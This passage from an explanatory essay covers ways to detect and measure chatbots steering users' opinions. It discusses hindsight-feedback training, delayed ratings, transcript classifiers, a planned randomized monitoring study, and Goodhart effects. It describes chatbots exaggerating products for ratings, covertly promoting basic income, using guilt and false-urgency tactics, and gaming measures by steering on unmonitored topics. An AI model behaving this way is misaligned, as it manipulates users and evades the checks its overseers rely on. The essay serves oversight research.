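*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed collecting the rating after the outcome instead. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so the method simulates them. An AI model plays a customer who talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy, and learns whether the product met her requirement before giving feedback. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, though training on a poor simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice.

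In a test of the result, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. They rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product. True utility ranges from −1, for a product that fails the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that meets it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
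|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, while their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point. But the researchers knew whether each television had the required feature and told the buyers. Users can't check an opinion about rent control the way buyers can check a television's features.

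In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect delayed ratings in everyday life. Their browser extension prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompted them again when it detected a later email on the same subject, such as a hotel booking. Over two weeks, eight people gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that it had been repealed.

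The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from learning about outcomes. The repeated questions also changed some participants, including one who said they had made her more aware of how often the chatbot affirmed her. A delayed rating, like a measure of long-term satisfaction, still misses influence that the user never discovers.

### Reading the conversations

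Reviewers can also look for misconduct in what a chatbot wrote. Besides the rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, a rate that would mean 76,000 such conversations a day out of 100 million. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

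This method covers far more people than any survey and can find rare cases that an average would hide. But it measures what could influence people, and seldom whether it did. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, partly because the classifiers assessed each conversation in isolation. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on.

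Akbulut and colleagues tested whether manipulative tactics predict influence. An AI judge checked the conversations about policy for eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ reliably in how often they changed people's minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change minds, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting. Counting manipulative tactics can therefore reveal bad conduct, but it is a poor substitute for measuring whether opinions changed.

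AI judges also need people to check them. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 judgements from paid workers, and more from experts, on only 499 replies. A human reviewer who doesn't know the research on rent control will also miss the nine omitted studies, as the user did.

Comparing versions of a chatbot helps detect influence that users don't notice. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, usually in a way that would look harmless to someone reading a single transcript. But that rate would be noticeably high if the ordinary version almost never mentions basic income. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send the same prompts to a chatbot over time and look for changes in its answers.

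### A monitoring study for one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot steers users' opinions on rent control. Most users never raise any given policy, so the company recruits 7,000 who have recently asked about housing and who agree to join a study of how AI affects opinions. Half of them, chosen at random, get the new version, and the rest get a reference version with an added instruction to present evidence on housing evenly. Outside reviewers check the reference version's answers.

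The main outcome is the average of five questions about rent control. Nobody told the chatbot which side to take, so the company commits in advance to two tests. One is whether opinions move towards either side overall, and the other is whether people move further in the direction they already leaned. Running two tests gives chance two opportunities, so each must meet a 2.5% standard, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to 19.0. To detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations with a ρ of 0.8, each group needs

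19.0 / 0.05² × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2,740 people.

If a fifth drop out, the company must start with about 3,420 per group, and 3,500 leaves a small margin.

| Survey | Questions, in order |
|---|---|
| Before the study | Opinions on rent control; facts about the research |
| Week 8 | The same, then a donation to divide between a tenants' group and a builders' group, then satisfaction; a random half also answer questions about influence |
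| Week 14 | The same, with questions about influence for everyone |

The study includes the donation because AI can change what people do without changing what they think. The questions about influence cover whether the chatbot seemed biased and what the user would think of rent control without it. They come last, and half the users don't see them until week 14, because asking about persuasion could put people on their guard. Users don't see their earlier answers. At $10 per survey, the study would cost at most $210,000, less than half the price Lambert gives for a smaller contract for comparison data.

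The company would treat a difference between the groups on either main test as a warning, regardless of the ratings. If users of the new version were at least as satisfied as the other group and reported no more influence, the company could not have detected the problem from its ordinary feedback. The warning would be more serious if the difference persisted to week 14, or if users of the new version knew less about the research. The company would then delay the release while reviewers compared the two versions' answers.

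A result of zero would rule out average shifts larger than about 0.04 standard deviations, but not a large effect on a few people or an effect on subjects the survey left out.

### Training on the results

The study produces one estimate for a whole version of the model, but training requires a score for each answer. The simplest use of the study is therefore to decide whether a version is fit to launch. To use the results in training, the company could identify the kinds of answer that differ between versions and test them in short experiments. It could then train a grader to give lower scores to the kinds that shift opinions while leaving people less informed.

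Hindsight ratings can serve directly as a training reward. Liang and colleagues' method also improved a model's scores on general tests of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy, although the training covered only shopping. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues for making long-term outcomes one of several training objectives while keeping immediate usefulness.

Any of these measures may stop working once a model trains on it. Under Goodhart's law, pressure to improve a figure tends to weaken its link with what it originally measured. If the company penalised every shift in opinion, the chatbot might learn to avoid contested questions. It might also keep steering people on subjects the survey doesn't cover. If the company rewarded high hindsight ratings from real users, the chatbot might learn to recommend products whose faults users rarely discover, or to persuade buyers to be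 content with what they got.

The company can reduce the danger by keeping at least one measure out of training and changing the survey topics each time. Even a measure used only for checking becomes less reliable if the company keeps testing new versions until one passes. Suppose a study detects 80% of versions with a given amount of influence. If the company tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

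### The ethics of experimenting on users

Companies already run trials in which different users get different models, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. A study of influence is more intrusive, because it records participants' political opinions alongside their conversations, and it may expose them to manipulation. Velez and colleagues obtained consent and set up alerts for conversations that suggested someone was at risk. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing histories on participants' own computers and asked permission each time they wanted to see part of one.

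Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their study, partly so that nobody would suffer real harm, and deceived participants about them. Everyone then watched a video explaining the deception and took a compulsory quiz on it. Researchers have a duty to debrief people they deceive, but debriefing may not undo a change of opinion.

The monitoring study is easier to justify than an experiment that instructs a chatbot to manipulate people, because the company would otherwise release the new version to everyone. The company should still decide beforehand what early result would make it stop the study.

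Protecting participants also limits what a study can find. People who know that a study is about influence may be harder to influence, as they were in some of the experiments on warnings. Excluding people in a crisis keeps them safe but leaves out those whom a manipulative system might affect most. No researcher could justify encouraging delusions to measure them, so evidence on the most serious harms has to come mainly from transcripts and from people who report their own experiences.

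### Influence that people might welcome

Even a perfect experiment cannot show whether an influence, such as the one that moved the volunteers 8 points on rent control, was legitimate. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate harm in the process, when a system bypasses someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, when that person ends up worse off. Their opinion measure could not distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, so they call it a measure of persuasion.

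The reference version in the monitoring study removes part of the ambiguity, because a departure from a balanced account is harder to defend than a departure from no account at all. But reviewers have to decide what counts as balanced, and if they share a mistaken view of the research, the study will flag a chatbot that corrects it.

The other methods can help to judge a shift in opinion. Transcripts show which techniques the chatbot used, factual questions show whether people became better informed, and a debriefing shows whether they stand by their new view. But these methods are less help when the disagreement is about values. Two people can know all twelve studies and still differ over whether cheaper rent for today's tenants is worth fewer new homes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* argues that developers who train for users' long-term welfare must state whose welfare they mean and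 according to which values. A company trying to reduce its chatbot's influence on users' views of rent control has to answer the same questions.
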